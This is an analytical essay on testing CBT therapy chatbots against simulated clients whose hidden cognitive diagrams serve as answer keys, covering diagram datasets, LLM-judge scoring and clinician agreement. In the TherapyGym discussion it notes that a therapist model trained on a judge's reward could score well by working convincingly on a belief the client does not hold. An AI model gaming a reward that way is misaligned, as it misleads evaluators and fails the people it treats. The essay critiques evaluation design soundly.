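# Scoring a therapy chatbot's case formulation against a simulated client's hidden beliefs

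## Case formulation, and what a simulated client makes testable

A case formulation is a therapist's working account of which beliefs and habits keep a client's distress going. In cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured form of talking treatment, the formulation is a cognitive model, which describes the client's beliefs, thoughts, emotions and behaviours, and how one leads to the next. The therapist infers the model from what the client says and uses it to choose what to work on. If the model is wrong, even a warm and well-organised therapist can spend the session on a peripheral problem.

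Developers now build chatbots that conduct CBT-style conversations, and researchers need a way to tell whether such a chatbot has understood what troubles the person it is talking to. In one approach, someone writes the client's cognitive model before the conversation begins. A language model receives this text, with instructions to speak as a person who holds those beliefs. The chatbot under test (the therapist model) then talks to this simulated client without seeing the text. Researchers can use the hidden cognitive model as an answer key, comparing it with what the client came to express, the chatbot's own account of the client, and the work the chatbot did.

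### The Cognitive Conceptualization Diagram

Much of this research uses the Cognitive Conceptualization Diagram (CCD), the psychologist Judith Beck's standard form for a cognitive model. The upper half covers what holds for the client across situations, and the lower half covers particular situations one at a time. The instructions in the Beck Institute's *(Traditional) Cognitive Conceptualization Diagram* give a question for each box. For the core belief box, it is which of the client's dysfunctional beliefs about themselves are most central. Therapists should generally fold the sheet in half and start at the bottom, with concrete events and the thoughts that went with them.

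A finished diagram links a client's life history to their present habits. The Beck Institute's *(Traditional) Cognitive Conceptualization Diagram Example* (2021) describes Abe, who lost contact with his father at eleven and whose overburdened mother criticised him whenever he fell short of her unrealistic expectations. He believes that he is incompetent and a failure. He also believes that it is important to be competent and reliable and, since becoming depressed, that he will be okay if he avoids challenges. He therefore avoids both challenges and asking for help.

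The Beck Institute's blank form, the *(Traditional) Cognitive Conceptualization Diagram Worksheet* (2018), has columns for three situations, each with a box for the "meaning" of the automatic thought, which is the natural step from a passing thought to a lasting belief. Research datasets use a shorter version without that box. *Patient-Ψ* (Wang, Milani and colleagues, 2024) defines the shorter version's eight components, and *Can You Share Your Story?* (Kim, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) prints a complete example from the same collection of diagrams, for a man who missed his alarm.

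| Component | What it holds | The man who missed his alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant history | Past events that contribute to the person's mental state | Substance abuse; he has been through rehab |
| Core belief | A deep, general belief about oneself, others or the world | "I am out of control." |
| Intermediate belief | A rule, attitude or assumption that follows from the core belief | Nothing he does will change his situation, and he has no control over himself |
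| Coping strategy | A way of managing negative emotions | Keeps his distance from his family, to escape negativity and conflict |
| Situation | An external event or context | He missed his alarm and woke up late for work |
| Automatic thought | The quick evaluative thought that the situation sets off | "My whole day is written off now, I might as well not do anything." |
| Emotion | The feeling that follows | Angry, mad, irritated, annoyed |
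| Behaviour | What the person then does | Called in sick, got drunk in the morning, fought with his girlfriend |

Oversleeping explains very little by itself, since many people oversleep and still go to work late. The client's automatic thought is that a late start means the whole day is lost. He thinks this because his core belief is that he is out of control, so he takes one slip as a sign that the rest will follow.

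Some entries don't fit the definitions neatly. The second half of the intermediate belief nearly repeats the core belief. A therapist who has heard about rehab and the morning's drinking would probably put drinking under coping, but the diagram puts it under behaviour and lists distance from the family under coping.

Two of the eight components, core beliefs and emotions, come from closed lists, and the other six are free text. Core beliefs have 19 categories, grouped under three headings (helpless, unlovable, worthless). The helpless group includes "I am out of control", "I am trapped" and "I am a failure, loser". Emotions have nine categories. Kim and colleagues also divide the components by depth. Situations, thoughts, emotions and behaviours are external, meaning people recognise them easily. Core beliefs, intermediate beliefs, coping strategies and the history behind them are internal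 and take reflection to uncover.

### Why a real client brings no answer key

Padesky (2021), in *Collaborative Case Conceptualization*, describes how a therapist and a real client work together over time through three levels of case formulation, each of which is a hypothesis. A descriptive formulation comes early and links the presenting problems to thoughts, moods and behaviours. A cross-sectional formulation identifies what triggers and maintains a problem across situations. Only the longitudinal formulation ties present difficulties to core beliefs and early development.

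Asking the client does not settle whether the hypothesis is right. Three counselling experts who reviewed simulated sessions for Kim and colleagues pointed out that real clients often do not know what to answer, because they are confused, have never thought about it or do not know where to begin. A client's agreement is also weak evidence. Young and Beck (1980) warn in *Cognitive Therapy Scale Rating Manual* that depressed patients often indicate understanding simply out of compliance. A second therapist could draw up a diagram independently, but if the two diagrams differed, nothing would show which was correct.

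With a simulated client, the diagram is written before the conversation starts. Wang and colleagues put the whole diagram into the prompt of the language model that plays the client. The prompt also tells the model to let the diagram shape its answers, never to refer to it directly, and to reveal deeper concerns only gradually. The man who missed his alarm believes he is out of control because the diagram's author gave him that belief. The diagram is therefore correct by construction as an answer key, provided that the author wrote a plausible person and that what the client says expresses the diagram.

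### From training people to testing chatbots

Wang and colleagues designed their simulated client for human trainees. They interviewed twelve clinicians and students, and all seven experts among them felt that formal training had not prepared them for real patients. Practising on classmates seemed artificial to them. The researchers therefore built PATIENT-Ψ, which GPT-4 plays from one of 106 diagrams, and PATIENT-Ψ-TRAINER, a practice tool that uses it.

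A trainee first picks one of six conversational styles: plain, upset, verbose, reserved, tangential or pleasing. The tool selects a diagram compatible with that style and shows the client's relevant history at the start, so the trainee doesn't have to infer that part of the diagram. The trainee then fills in a blank diagram, in any order, while chatting with the client. After the trainee submits it, the tool shows the original beside the trainee's version, and the trainee can return to the chat to refine it.

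Twenty experts and 13 trainees each did two sessions with PATIENT-Ψ and two with a baseline, GPT-4 with only a general instruction to play someone with depression or anxiety. They compared the two on a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favour PATIENT-Ψ-TRAINER. The experts gave it 1.4 for improving overall skills and 1.0 for identifying beliefs, and the trainees gave it 1.1 and 0.9. All the experts wanted the original diagram shown at the end, and one thought the exercise "much less helpful" without the answers. But the baseline had no diagram to reveal and no choice of styles, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of seeing the diagram from that of a more lifelike client.

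Wang and colleagues did not score the trainees' diagrams, so they do not report how many boxes trainees filled in correctly or whether a second attempt was more accurate than the first. They state in their limitations that they measured only perceived gains, after two sessions, and that assessing objective skill would require randomised trials.

To test chatbots with this procedure, a therapist model has to replace the trainee, and a rule for comparing texts has to replace the trainee's own judgment. Kim and colleagues made both changes in their framework, MindVoyager. The therapist model starts with what an intake form would contain (name, age, job and reason for seeking help) and has to find out the rest. They criticized earlier evaluations for measuring whether the client felt better or received good solutions, and for relying on simulated clients who explained their own thought patterns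 within the first few exchanges. With such clients, the therapist model doesn't have to discover those patterns itself.

### Eliciting, naming and targeting a belief

"Understanding the client" covers several achievements, and a chatbot can manage some without the others. Young and Beck describe a sequence in which grasping the patient's inner world leads to an accurate conceptualization, which then leads to an effective strategy. They add that interventions will probably fail if the therapist aims them at cognitions that are not central to the patient's view of reality.

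Elicitation means getting the client to voice a belief. Suppose a chatbot hears about the missed alarm, asks how the man has been sleeping and offers advice on morning routines. He talks about the alarm, the drinking and the quarrel, but never voices the belief. If the chatbot instead asks what a bad start to the day means to him, he might voice it by answering that it is always like this, and that once something slips he cannot stop himself.

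The chatbot still has to name the belief correctly. It might say in summary that the man seems to see himself as a failure. That would be wrong, even though "I am a failure, loser" is listed under the same heading as his actual belief. The error matters for treatment because a therapist treating a sense of failure would look for things the man has done well, and he could agree that he is good at his job while remaining convinced that he cannot stop himself once a day goes wrong.

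A chatbot can also name the correct belief without eliciting it. If it learns of the substance abuse at the outset, it might guess "loss of control" in its first reply. A comparison with the key would count that as a hit, although the client has not voiced the belief. This matters for therapy because, as Young and Beck observed, patients often adopt new perspectives more readily when they come to their own conclusions.

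Targeting means directing the therapeutic work at the belief. A chatbot could state the man's core belief word for word and then spend the rest of the time on a louder alarm clock and an apology to his girlfriend. A chatbot that helps him question whether the whole day is really written off is harder to judge. This is ordinary CBT and may salvage the day, but it doesn't address the belief that will produce the same thought at the next slip. Work aimed at the core belief would review times when something went wrong and he did steer himself, such as getting through rehab.

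Timing determines whether the narrower work counts as a miss. Young and Beck think behavioural goals are likely to be more useful than strictly cognitive ones early in treatment and with severely depressed patients. They also accept that a central problem may not be treatable yet. A score that requires work on the core belief in every session would therefore penalise some good therapy.

### Ratings without a key

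Evaluators more often rate a therapy chatbot's sessions than compare them with an answer key. The usual instrument is the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS), which Jeffrey Young and Aaron Beck developed in 1980 for observers of human therapists. The Beck Institute's *Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS)* (2021) lists eleven items, each scored from 0 to 6, with written descriptions for the even scores. The institute's 2022 revision kept the same eleven. Six cover general skills such as agenda-setting, collaboration and understanding (which includes empathy), and five cover conceptualization, strategy and technique. Other studies use looser scales for empathy, fluency or helpfulness. The rater may be a clinician or an LLM judge, a language model that scores the transcript using the rubric. Young and Beck say the most serious problem with human raters is a "halo effect", in which a good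 general impression raises the score on every item. LLM judges can prefer the wrong option. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 and Llama 3 rate the realism of simulated clients, both models favoured the plain baseline, while experts favoured the diagram-based client.

The eighth item, focusing on key cognitions or behaviours, is the closest to formulation. A therapist earns 4 for working on thoughts relevant to the problem when more central ones were available, and 6 for working on the most relevant ones. Without an answer key, the rater has to infer from the transcript which cognitions are central. If the man who missed his alarm never voices his core belief, a session that works skilfully on "my whole day is written off" may seem to deserve a 6. A rater with the diagram would see that there was a more central belief to find.

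*TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) runs its simulated clients from the 106 PATIENT-Ψ diagrams and an enlarged set of 13,093, but scores the dialogues without the diagrams. For calibration, two CBT practitioners rated 116 dialogues of ten turns each, five per speaker, on the eleven CTRS items and on four safety labels: giving medical opinions or medication advice, and failing to address a crisis, abuse or impaired functioning. On the dialogues both rated, their agreement was moderate (Krippendorff's α, which corrects for chance, averaged 0.52). The best LLM judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached an average rank correlation of 0.56 with the human scores. It received the dialogue, the rubric and sample utterances for each skill, but not the client's diagram.

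Huang and colleagues then used the judge's scores as a reward to train a small therapist model, Qwen3-4B. For a dialogue d the reward was

R(d) = Σ CTRSᵢ(d)/6 − 0.1 × (number of safety labels violated in d),

with the sum running over the nine items on which the human raters agreed well enough. Guided discovery and the application of CBT techniques dropped out. Practitioners who did not know which version they were reading rated 20 dialogues from before training and 20 from after. On a scale from 0 to 1 the average skill score rose from 0.15 to 0.57, the score for focusing on key cognitions from 0.13 to 0.67, and the rate of safety violations fell from 0.38 to 0.20. The gain does not look like a trick of vocabulary, because inserting CBT terms into 320 existing sessions left the judge's overall score practically unchanged (0.232 before, 0.228 after). But no term in the reward refers to the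 client's beliefs as written, so a model could earn the higher focusing score by working convincingly on a belief that the client does not have.

Huang and colleagues did use the diagrams as an answer key once, to check the simulated client. An annotator read 40 conversations and correctly matched each to one of ten candidate profiles; guessing would have gotten about four right. The client's history or situation alone might have been enough to identify the profile, so the result doesn't show how clearly the core beliefs came through. Huang and colleagues report no similar comparison between the diagrams and how the therapist models understood their clients.

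## The hidden cognitive model as an answer key

Psychologists wrote the diagrams that simulated clients speak from in the collection Wang and colleagues built. A language model did most of the writing for a later, much larger collection. Who writes a diagram affects how much of it a chatbot can fill in correctly without listening to the client.

### Keys written by psychologists

Wang and colleagues knew of no existing collection of realistic cognitive models. Privacy rules make real ones hard to obtain, and inventing them takes clinical training. The team had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo summarise transcripts of CBT sessions from Alexander Street, a database that university libraries subscribe to. Two clinical psychologists on the team then used ideas from the summaries to invent new cases and drew a diagram for each, aiming for diversity and realism. The collection, PATIENT-Ψ-CM, has 106 diagrams.

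None of the cognitive models describes an actual patient, so nobody can check a core belief against what someone said in therapy. Because the two psychologists worked together, there are also no independent versions of the same case to compare. The answer key depends on their judgment of how a person with a given history and set of beliefs would think and act.

Each diagram covers one situation. Family life accounts for 25 diagrams, pressure at work for 20, relationships for 19 and social occasions for 18. Personal growth, money and daily stress account for 8 each.

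A client can have several core beliefs. The psychologists put 94 of the 106 clients under "helpless", 71 under "unlovable" and 15 under "worthless", for a total of 180 labels. At least 59 clients must therefore have both the "helpless" and "unlovable" labels. The 19 finer categories overlap even more, with 453 labels in all, or about four per client.

| Heading | Clients | What clients believe they are, with the number who hold each belief |
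|---|---|---|
| Helpless | 94 | Powerless, weak or vulnerable (48); helpless (47); incompetent (40); trapped (39); out of control (34); a failure or loser (26); needy (10); a victim (9); defective (8) |
| Unlovable | 71 | Unlovable (59); certain to be abandoned (32); undesirable or unwanted (31); certain to be alone (30); certain to be rejected (21); unattractive (0) |
| Worthless | 15 | Worthless or a waste (13); immoral (4); bad, in the sense of dangerous, toxic or evil (2); undeserving of life (0) |

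A chatbot that called every client helpless would be correct for 94 of the 106 clients, so the skew alone can raise some scores. Some categories are also empty. For example, no client in the collection believes "I don't deserve to live", so a test built on it cannot show whether a chatbot would notice someone who does.

Some of the finer labels are also hard to tell apart. It is difficult to imagine a client saying something that shows he believes he is helpless but not that he is powerless, weak and vulnerable. Other pairs differ in ways that matter for treatment. For example, a client who expects people to abandon her has had, or thinks she has had, people to lose, while a client who thinks nobody wants her may never have let anyone get close.

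### Keys filled in by a language model

In *CCD-CBT*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) made 7,500 diagrams to generate dialogues for training a therapist model. They started from C2D2, a Chinese dataset of everyday situations, the negative automatic thoughts people have in them, and the "thinking trap" in each thought, meaning a habitual error such as treating one slip as total failure. For each diagram, they gave GPT-4o a situation, the automatic thoughts and the thinking traps, and it filled in the rest.

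The prompt gave GPT-4o the role of a CBT therapist and a short account of how the boxes connect. Core beliefs form in childhood, coping strategies develop to deal with them, and a core belief and a situation together produce the automatic thought. GPT-4o had to choose the core belief from helpless, unlovable and worthless, and emotions from a list of seven that lacks the "hurt" and "suspicious" of PATIENT-Ψ-CM. It filled in everything else as free text. The definitions are not always consistent. An appendix describes the behaviour box as bodily sensations, such as a racing heart, but the example in the prompt has an action there.

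In that example, a woman is about to leave for the cinema when a friend rings in need of support. She thinks she has to give up the film, though she wants to see it. The completed diagram lists her core belief, which is that she is worthless. Her rule is that she must meet other people's expectations to prove her worth, and she copes by helping too much. Her history includes an aunt who died before the woman could carry out the aunt's last wishes.

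For the 7,500 diagrams, C2D2 supplied the equivalents of the phone call and the thought about the film, and GPT-4o inferred the core belief from them. The phone call also fits the belief "unlovable," which another therapist might have written for the same evening, on the theory that the woman expects friends to drop her if she lets them down.

This way of working creates a problem for testing. Call the situation s and the automatic thought t, and leave the thinking traps aside. GPT-4o picks core belief b with some probability p(b | s, t). Clients tend to mention both the situation and the thought early on, since these are what they came to talk about. A therapist model that has learned from similar text will have roughly the same probabilities. If it names the likeliest belief, it matches the key with probability

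max over b of p(b | s, t).

As an invented example, suppose that for a certain situation and thought GPT-4o would write "helpless" 80% of the time, "worthless" 15% and "unlovable" 5%. The therapist model could match the key 80% of the time by always answering "helpless", without asking about beliefs. Even if it drew its answer at random from the same probabilities, it would match the key 0.80² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 66.5% of the time, about twice the rate of guessing evenly among the three beliefs.

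Here the score would largely measure whether two language models tend to make the same inferences, even though inferring a belief from little information is a real clinical skill that therapists use constantly. But nobody could deduce the woman's aunt from a cancelled trip to the cinema, so a chatbot has to learn about her from the client. This makes the history box a better test of listening than the core belief box, although therapy would work on the core belief.

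The remedy is to have the therapist model fill in the diagram twice, first from the situation and thought alone, then again after talking to the client. The first score is the baseline, and the difference between the two is what the conversation added. Liu and colleagues report high similarity between their system's reconstructed diagrams and the originals, but give no such baseline. When generating the training dialogues, they also used GPT-4o as the client, the therapist and the agent that reconstructs the diagram, so the same model had written the answer key and then tried to recover it.

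The baseline is also needed when psychologists write the diagrams. A chatbot that knows CBT theory can guess much of a diagram from an event such as a missed alarm, and the label counts would help it further, although it doesn't have a near copy of the psychologist's own inference.

### Choosing the belief first

*PATIENTACT* (Sabour, NG and colleagues, 2026) creates its clients in the opposite order. Its generator starts with a short description of a situation and randomly draws a core belief theme, with helpless, unlovable and worthless equally likely. It also draws an attachment style, a lasting way of relating to the people one depends on. GPT-5.4 then writes a detailed profile based on all three. Because the theme doesn't depend on the situation, a chatbot given only the situation could guess the theme correctly no more than a third of the time.

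With this method, the belief may not come through in the finished profile. To test this, Sabour and colleagues worked with an expert in clinical psychology to write 40 situations, half typical of depression and half of anxiety, and generated a profile for each. Ten annotators with a background in psychology each read twelve profiles and tried to name the theme and the attachment style. Each profile had three readers.

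Annotators named the intended theme 64.2% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. Most of their errors came from confusing "helpless" with "worthless" or "unlovable". Sabour and colleagues suggest that helplessness involves a sense of inadequacy, as worthlessness does, and a dependence on others, as being unlovable does. Annotators recognised attachment style more often, at 77.5%, although one who always answered "disorganized" would have scored 54%.

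The readers agreed with each other more than they agreed with the key, which follows from the agreement statistic that Sabour and colleagues report, a Fleiss' κ of 0.65 for the core belief theme. It is defined as

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where P is the share of reader pairs who chose the same theme and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. With three themes Pₑ is at least 1/3, so P must be at least 1/3 + 0.65 × 2/3, or about 77%. Pairs in which both readers were right cannot make up more than 64.2% of the total. In at least 12% of pairs, then, both readers chose the same wrong theme.

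Careless mistakes would vary more than that. It seems more likely that some profiles suggest the client has a different belief from the one the generator started with. A chatbot that reached the same conclusion as the readers would lose marks, even though a clinical supervisor who read the profile might well agree with the chatbot.

The same annotators gave the profiles average ratings of 4.43 out of 5 for clinical plausibility and 4.38 for internal consistency. These general ratings did not reveal the problem, because a client can be believable even when the belief in the key is hard to identify. The annotators also read the whole profile, whereas a therapist model has only what the client tells it.

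### How far clinicians agree about a client

A chatbot might misread a simulated client because the client's profile was poorly generated. Studies in which clinicians formulate the same case show how much of the difficulty lies in formulation itself. *How reliable are case formulations?* (Flinn, Braham and das Nair, 2014) reviewed 18 such studies, six of which used cognitive formulations. Clinicians generally agreed more about a client's overt difficulties than about the underlying beliefs inferred from theory. A less systematic review by Bieling and Kuyken (2003) had reached the same conclusion.

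Persons, Mooney and Padesky (1995) had clinicians list each client's problems and then use a 0-to-10 scale to rate the relevance of each underlying mechanism on a ready-made list. Persons and Bertagnolli (1999), in *Inter-rater reliability of cognitive-behavioral case formulations of depression*, repeated the exercise with interviews from Persons's private practice. Kuyken, Fothergill and colleagues (2005), in *The reliability and quality of cognitive case formulation*, had participants complete Judith Beck's diagram, and Beck supplied the benchmark. In a study by Dudley and colleagues (2010), a clinical psychologist played a client with psychosis, and an expert panel wrote the benchmark.

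| Study | Who formulated, and from what | Described problems | Inferred beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persons, Mooney and Padesky | 46 clinicians; recordings of two clients with depression and anxiety | Agreement on single problems from 13% to 97.8% for one client, 67.4% to 100% for the other | Reliability from 0.07 to 0.70 for one judge, 0.27 to 0.92 for five |
| Persons and Bertagnolli | 47 clinicians; recorded first interviews with depressed women, three cases | Clinicians identified 67% of the problems | Average reliability 0.37 for one judge, 0.72 for five |
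| Kuyken and colleagues | 115 participants, from students to accredited therapists; video and assessment measures | Participants agreed with each other and with the benchmark | Agreement fell as the items became more theoretical |
| Dudley and colleagues | Clinicians and students; 30-minute video and a timeline | 91.6% agreement on overt behaviour | Less agreement on core beliefs and assumptions; items overall ranged from 8.9% to 95% |

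The reliability coefficient in the last column is 1 when judges agree perfectly and near 0 when their agreement is no better than chance. The figures for five judges look reassuring, and it is easy to read them as evidence that clinicians see the same beliefs. They follow almost entirely from the figures for one judge. If a single judge has reliability r, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts that the average of k judges will have reliability

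kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Averaging across five judges raises a reliability of 0.07 to 0.27 and one of 0.70 to 0.92, exactly the range in the 1995 study. It raises the replication's 0.37 to 0.75, close to the 0.72 observed. Averaging cancels out individual differences, but it does not bring any two clinicians closer to agreement. A therapist works alone with a client, so the single-judge figure describes that situation. For an answer key, though, a panel of five psychologists working separately would probably produce a steadier diagram than one psychologist.

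Asking clinicians about a specific situation improves agreement less than one might hope. Persons and Bertagnolli gave some of their clinicians a specific context for judging the client's beliefs, and agreement did not improve. Flinn and colleagues count a study by Mumma and Smith (2001) as a success for situation-specific formulations because the combined reliability of ten raters was between 0.83 and 0.94. For a single rater, it was between 0.33 and 0.63, close to the results for whole cases.

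Kuyken and colleagues compared practitioners' formulations with an expert's diagram, which is the nearest human equivalent of scoring a chatbot against a key. Accredited practitioners generally came closer to the expert's diagram than others did, but students who had not yet qualified agreed more often on the core belief "I'm unlovable". Quality varied widely, and only 44% of the formulations were rated at least good enough. Flinn and colleagues report that fewer than a third of the items in this study and in Dudley's reached 70% agreement, even among accredited clinicians. Flinn and colleagues could not tell whether the case in Kuyken's study was real or fictional.

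A more recent literature review, Spencer's (2024) doctoral thesis at Newcastle University, also found low agreement, and little consistency in how researchers measure it. The problem is not limited to CBT. In *Psychodynamic case formulations without technical language*, raters judged how similar pairs of formulations were. Matched pairs scored an average of 4.8 for the events that had made the patient vulnerable and 3.9 for the inferred mechanisms, while mismatched pairs scored 2.0 and 1.7. The clinicians were therefore far from guessing. They described a recognisable patient but differed about the underlying mechanisms.

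Judging by these results, a chatbot that identifies the situation and the behaviour but misses the core belief does what many qualified therapists do with a client they have only seen on video. That may not be good enough, but a low score for core beliefs means little until clinicians have been scored on the same simulated clients.

### Rival formulations of the same client

Liu and colleagues call each diagram the client's "ground-truth" cognitive profile. The term is accurate in the sense that the author stipulated the client's beliefs.

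But the chatbot has to work from what the client says, and a different diagram might explain all of it. The man who missed his alarm tells the chatbot that his whole day is ruined, and that he called in sick, got drunk and quarrelled with his girlfriend. He could say this because he believes he is out of control, or because he believes he is a failure and one more failure made the rest of the day seem pointless.

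In terms of probability, let K be the belief in the key and R its rival. Then

odds of K over R after the conversation = odds before × P(what he said | K) / P(what he said | R).

If both beliefs make his words equally likely, the fraction equals 1 and the conversation gives no evidence about which belief is correct. The chatbot must then rely on its prior guess. Scoring that guess adds noise, or rewards the chatbot for a prior that matches the beliefs the key's author tends to write.

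The clinical psychologist Gillian Butler, whom Flinn and colleagues cite, thinks low agreement between clinicians is inevitable because there is no single correct way to formulate a case, and two different formulations may be equally valuable. On her view, looking for one right diagram is a mistake, and giving a simulated client an answer key repeats it by stipulating that one diagram is correct.

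I think this objection applies to many existing keys but not to the method itself. Whoever writes a simulated client chooses the evidence as well as the belief, so they can include evidence that distinguishes the rival beliefs. Suppose the diagram gives the man a second situation, an invitation to a friend's party. If he believes he is out of control, he might think, "If I have one drink I won't be able to stop." If he believes he is a failure, he might think, "Everyone there has done more with their life than I have." A chatbot that asks about the party can tell the two beliefs apart. If it asks only about the alarm and names the wrong belief, it is fair to mark the answer wrong, because the chatbot could have found the evidence by asking.

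Beck's worksheet covers three situations, so a therapist can look for a meaning that recurs across them. The diagrams in PATIENT-Ψ-CM have one situation each, so they don't allow the comparison that would most help distinguish one core belief from another. Adding situations would take little work and would bring the answer keys closer to ordinary clinical practice.

An author can also check whether the separation has worked by writing two clients with the same history, the same missed alarm and the same automatic thought, who differ only in their core belief and whatever follows from it. Both clients answer the same questions, and readers who have not seen the diagrams try to say which client is which. If they can't, the belief is in the prompt but makes no visible difference to the client, and the author should rewrite the pair or leave it out of the test. The annotators in the PATIENTACT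 study did something similar with written profiles. Transcripts would be a stricter test, since the language model that plays the client may not express everything in its profile.

Rival formulations can also be compared for real patients. Mumma and Mooney (2007), in *Comparing the Validity of Alternative Cognitive Case Formulations*, treated the choice between them as an empirical question, to be approached with repeated measurements over time. Even if all formulations are hypotheses, as Butler holds, they can make different predictions, and some turn out worse than others.

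Building clients this way has drawbacks. An author can rule out only the rival formulations they think of, and weak rivals are easy to rule out. Flinn and colleagues raise this worry about studies in which judges compared a formulation with plausible but less relevant alternatives. If the alternatives were too weak, the high agreement means little. Clients chosen because readers could tell them apart will also have beliefs that show more clearly than most people's do. A chatbot that does well with them shows that it can find a belief when the evidence is available. Real clients often reveal less, and for some of them two formulations may fit equally well until well into therapy.

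Rivals also matter less when they lead to the same treatment. A therapist would probably do the same thing next week whether a client is "helpless" or "powerless, weak, vulnerable". But "out of control" and "a failure" call for different work with the man who missed his alarm, so an author should spend the effort on pairs like this.

### What a CBT diagram leaves out

All 19 core beliefs in PATIENT-Ψ-CM are about the self. By definition, core beliefs can also be about other people and the world, but the list has no entry for beliefs like "people will use me if I let them" or "nowhere is safe". If such a belief drives a client's distress, the author has to translate it into something like "I am a victim" or put it in one of the free-text boxes. A chatbot that correctly names the original belief could then fail to match the label.

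Sabour and colleagues criticise the diagram for recording what a client thinks and feels without explaining why. Their own profiles follow the 5Ps, a case formulation format that therapists of different schools can use. It covers the problem that brings the client to therapy (presenting), what set off the current episode (precipitating), what made the client vulnerable (predisposing), what keeps the problem going (perpetuating) and what helps (protective). In a perpetuating cycle, avoidance might bring brief relief, then greater isolation and a lower mood. The profiles also describe patterns in the client's relationships: what she wants from someone, how she expects that person to respond, and what she does as a result. For example, she may want to be heard without judgment, expect the other person to lose patience, and so avoid talking about her feelings.

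The criticism goes a little too far. The diagram does have a box for relevant history, and Abe's shows how a critical mother and an absent father could have led him to believe he is incompetent. The coping strategies in the diagram also often keep a problem going, as when Abe avoids challenges and never finds out that he could meet them. But the diagram has no separate place for what set off the present episode, and no place for strengths. For the man who missed his alarm, the key lists rehab only as history, so a chatbot that recognised it as a strength would get no points for doing so.

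A longer profile does not automatically make a better client. Sabour and colleagues compared their simulated clients, PATIENTACT, with those of PATIENT-Ψ in 15-turn conversations with the same therapist agent. Three annotators, blind to the system, rated 20 conversations from each. PATIENTACT scored 4.15 out of 5 for realism and PATIENT-Ψ 3.52. Sabour and colleagues conclude that the depth and quality of the profile matter more than the mechanisms that control the client's behaviour, but another of their tests casts doubt on this. PATIENTACT normally releases parts of the profile only as the client comes to trust the therapist. When they instead put the entire profile into the prompt, as PATIENT-Ψ does with its diagram, realism dropped to 3.27 and the client scored below PATIENT-Ψ on all five scales. The samples are small, but the richer profile does not seem to have produced the gain on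 its own.

The case for adding boxes to the answer key is that a test could then cover more of what a therapist needs to know. A chatbot could correctly name a client's belief that she is unlovable and still miss the weekly cycle of cancelled plans that keeps confirming it. It could also miss problems that are not beliefs. The experts Wang and colleagues interviewed said patients often arrive with several difficulties at once, including other mental health conditions and poverty. Eight of the 106 diagrams concern money, but the format still explains the client's distress through beliefs, even though a client who cannot pay the rent may see the situation accurately.

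A CBT key is also a poor standard for a chatbot that practises another kind of therapy. Flinn and colleagues note that a cognitive therapist is likely to look for cognitive mechanisms, while a psychodynamic therapist may attend to unconscious processes. A psychodynamic chatbot might reasonably explain the reaction of the woman who missed her film by her guilt towards her dead aunt, but the key would offer only "worthless" for comparison. One of the experts interviewed for PATIENT-Ψ expected real patients to pose a similar problem for every school of therapy: "People probably aren't going to fit neatly into the modality."

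## How the simulated client reveals, withholds or invents

Suppose the man who missed his alarm answers a chatbot's first question by saying that he believes he is out of control, that he has a history of substance abuse, and that he copes by keeping away from his family. The chatbot can copy this into a blank diagram and match the answer key in three boxes. Any other opening question would have led to the same matches, so the score reflects how frank the client is rather than how well the chatbot questions him.

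A client who never gives anything away spoils the test as well, because skilled and clumsy chatbots then fail alike. To separate them, the test needs a large value of

P(client voices the belief | skilled questions) − P(client voices the belief | clumsy questions).

The difference between the two probabilities is close to zero if the client recites the key, because both are then close to 1, or if the client hides the belief whatever anyone asks, because both are then close to 0.

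### Instructions to hold back

In PATIENT-Ψ, the client model has the whole diagram from the start, and only the wording of the prompt keeps it from reciting it. Wang and colleagues instruct the model not to refer to the diagram directly, to use natural language with hesitations and pauses, and to limit each reply to five sentences. They want deeper concerns to come out gradually because real patients often talk for a long time before they touch on sensitive matters. But the system doesn't check whether the therapist has done anything to earn a disclosure, so a client may open up on the eighth turn simply because seven turns have gone by.

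The conversational styles make some clients harder to read than others. A reserved client gives brief, vague answers and needs encouragement. A tangential client starts to answer and then changes the subject. A verbose client gives so much detail that the therapist struggles to guide the conversation. An upset client argues with the therapist's suggestions. The two psychologists who wrote the diagrams also marked which styles suit each diagram.

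The pleasing style makes scoring harder because the client plays down symptoms and agrees readily with the therapist, even without understanding or meaning it. If a chatbot suggests to such a client that he sees himself as a failure, he will probably say yes, whether or not that belief is in his diagram. A scorer should therefore count a belief as elicited only when the client puts it in his own words.

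Twenty experts rated how accurately the clients reflected their diagrams, giving 40 ratings for each component. They rated 80% to 88% of the clients very or extremely accurate, depending on the component. The average rating was 4.2 out of 5 for core beliefs and 4.0 for overall accuracy. This is encouraging for using the diagram as an answer key, since a chatbot cannot find a belief that the client doesn't express.

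The experts' accuracy ratings are less informative about withholding, because a client that read the diagram aloud would also have received top marks. The experts also had to compare the client with the diagram to judge accuracy, and it is much easier to recognise a belief in someone's remarks after reading it than to infer it beforehand.

The realism ratings are more useful for judging withholding. The experts found the GPT-4 baseline too forthcoming, and one said a session with it felt "almost like doing therapy with a therapist". On a scale from −2 to 2, they favoured PATIENT-Ψ by 1.3 for conversational style and 1.1 for emotional states, but by only 0.6 for maladaptive cognitions, the unhelpful patterns of thought the diagram is meant to supply. Much of the gain in realism may therefore have come from the style instructions, which the baseline lacked.

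Accuracy and realism can also conflict. One expert suggested that the client use more explicit emotion words, because a text conversation has no face or tone of voice. Another, who works with people from prisons, said that they tend not to use feeling words at all. Similarly, the belief "I am out of control" matches the answer key exactly, but a person is more likely to say something like "once it starts, that's the day gone". A scorer has to interpret more when the client departs from the wording of his diagram.

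### Clients who know themselves too well

Kim and colleagues gave three counselling experts twenty sessions in which GPT-4o-mini played both client and therapist, and asked how the clients differed from real ones. The most common complaint was excess self-awareness, at 36.11% of the feedback. Too much openness about experiences made up 26.39%, too much openness to suggestions 19.44%, and rapid changes of emotion 11.11%. These percentages would fit a total of 72 comments, 26 of them about self-awareness. They are shares of comments, so we can't tell from them how many of the twenty sessions had each fault.

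A client may not tell a therapist about a belief because he is unwilling to share it or because he is unaware of it. One client may know that he feels out of control but need a reason to trust the therapist before he admits it. Another may be willing to talk but need questions that help him notice what his bad days have in common. A test that varies only how talkative the client is would not distinguish between these two problems.

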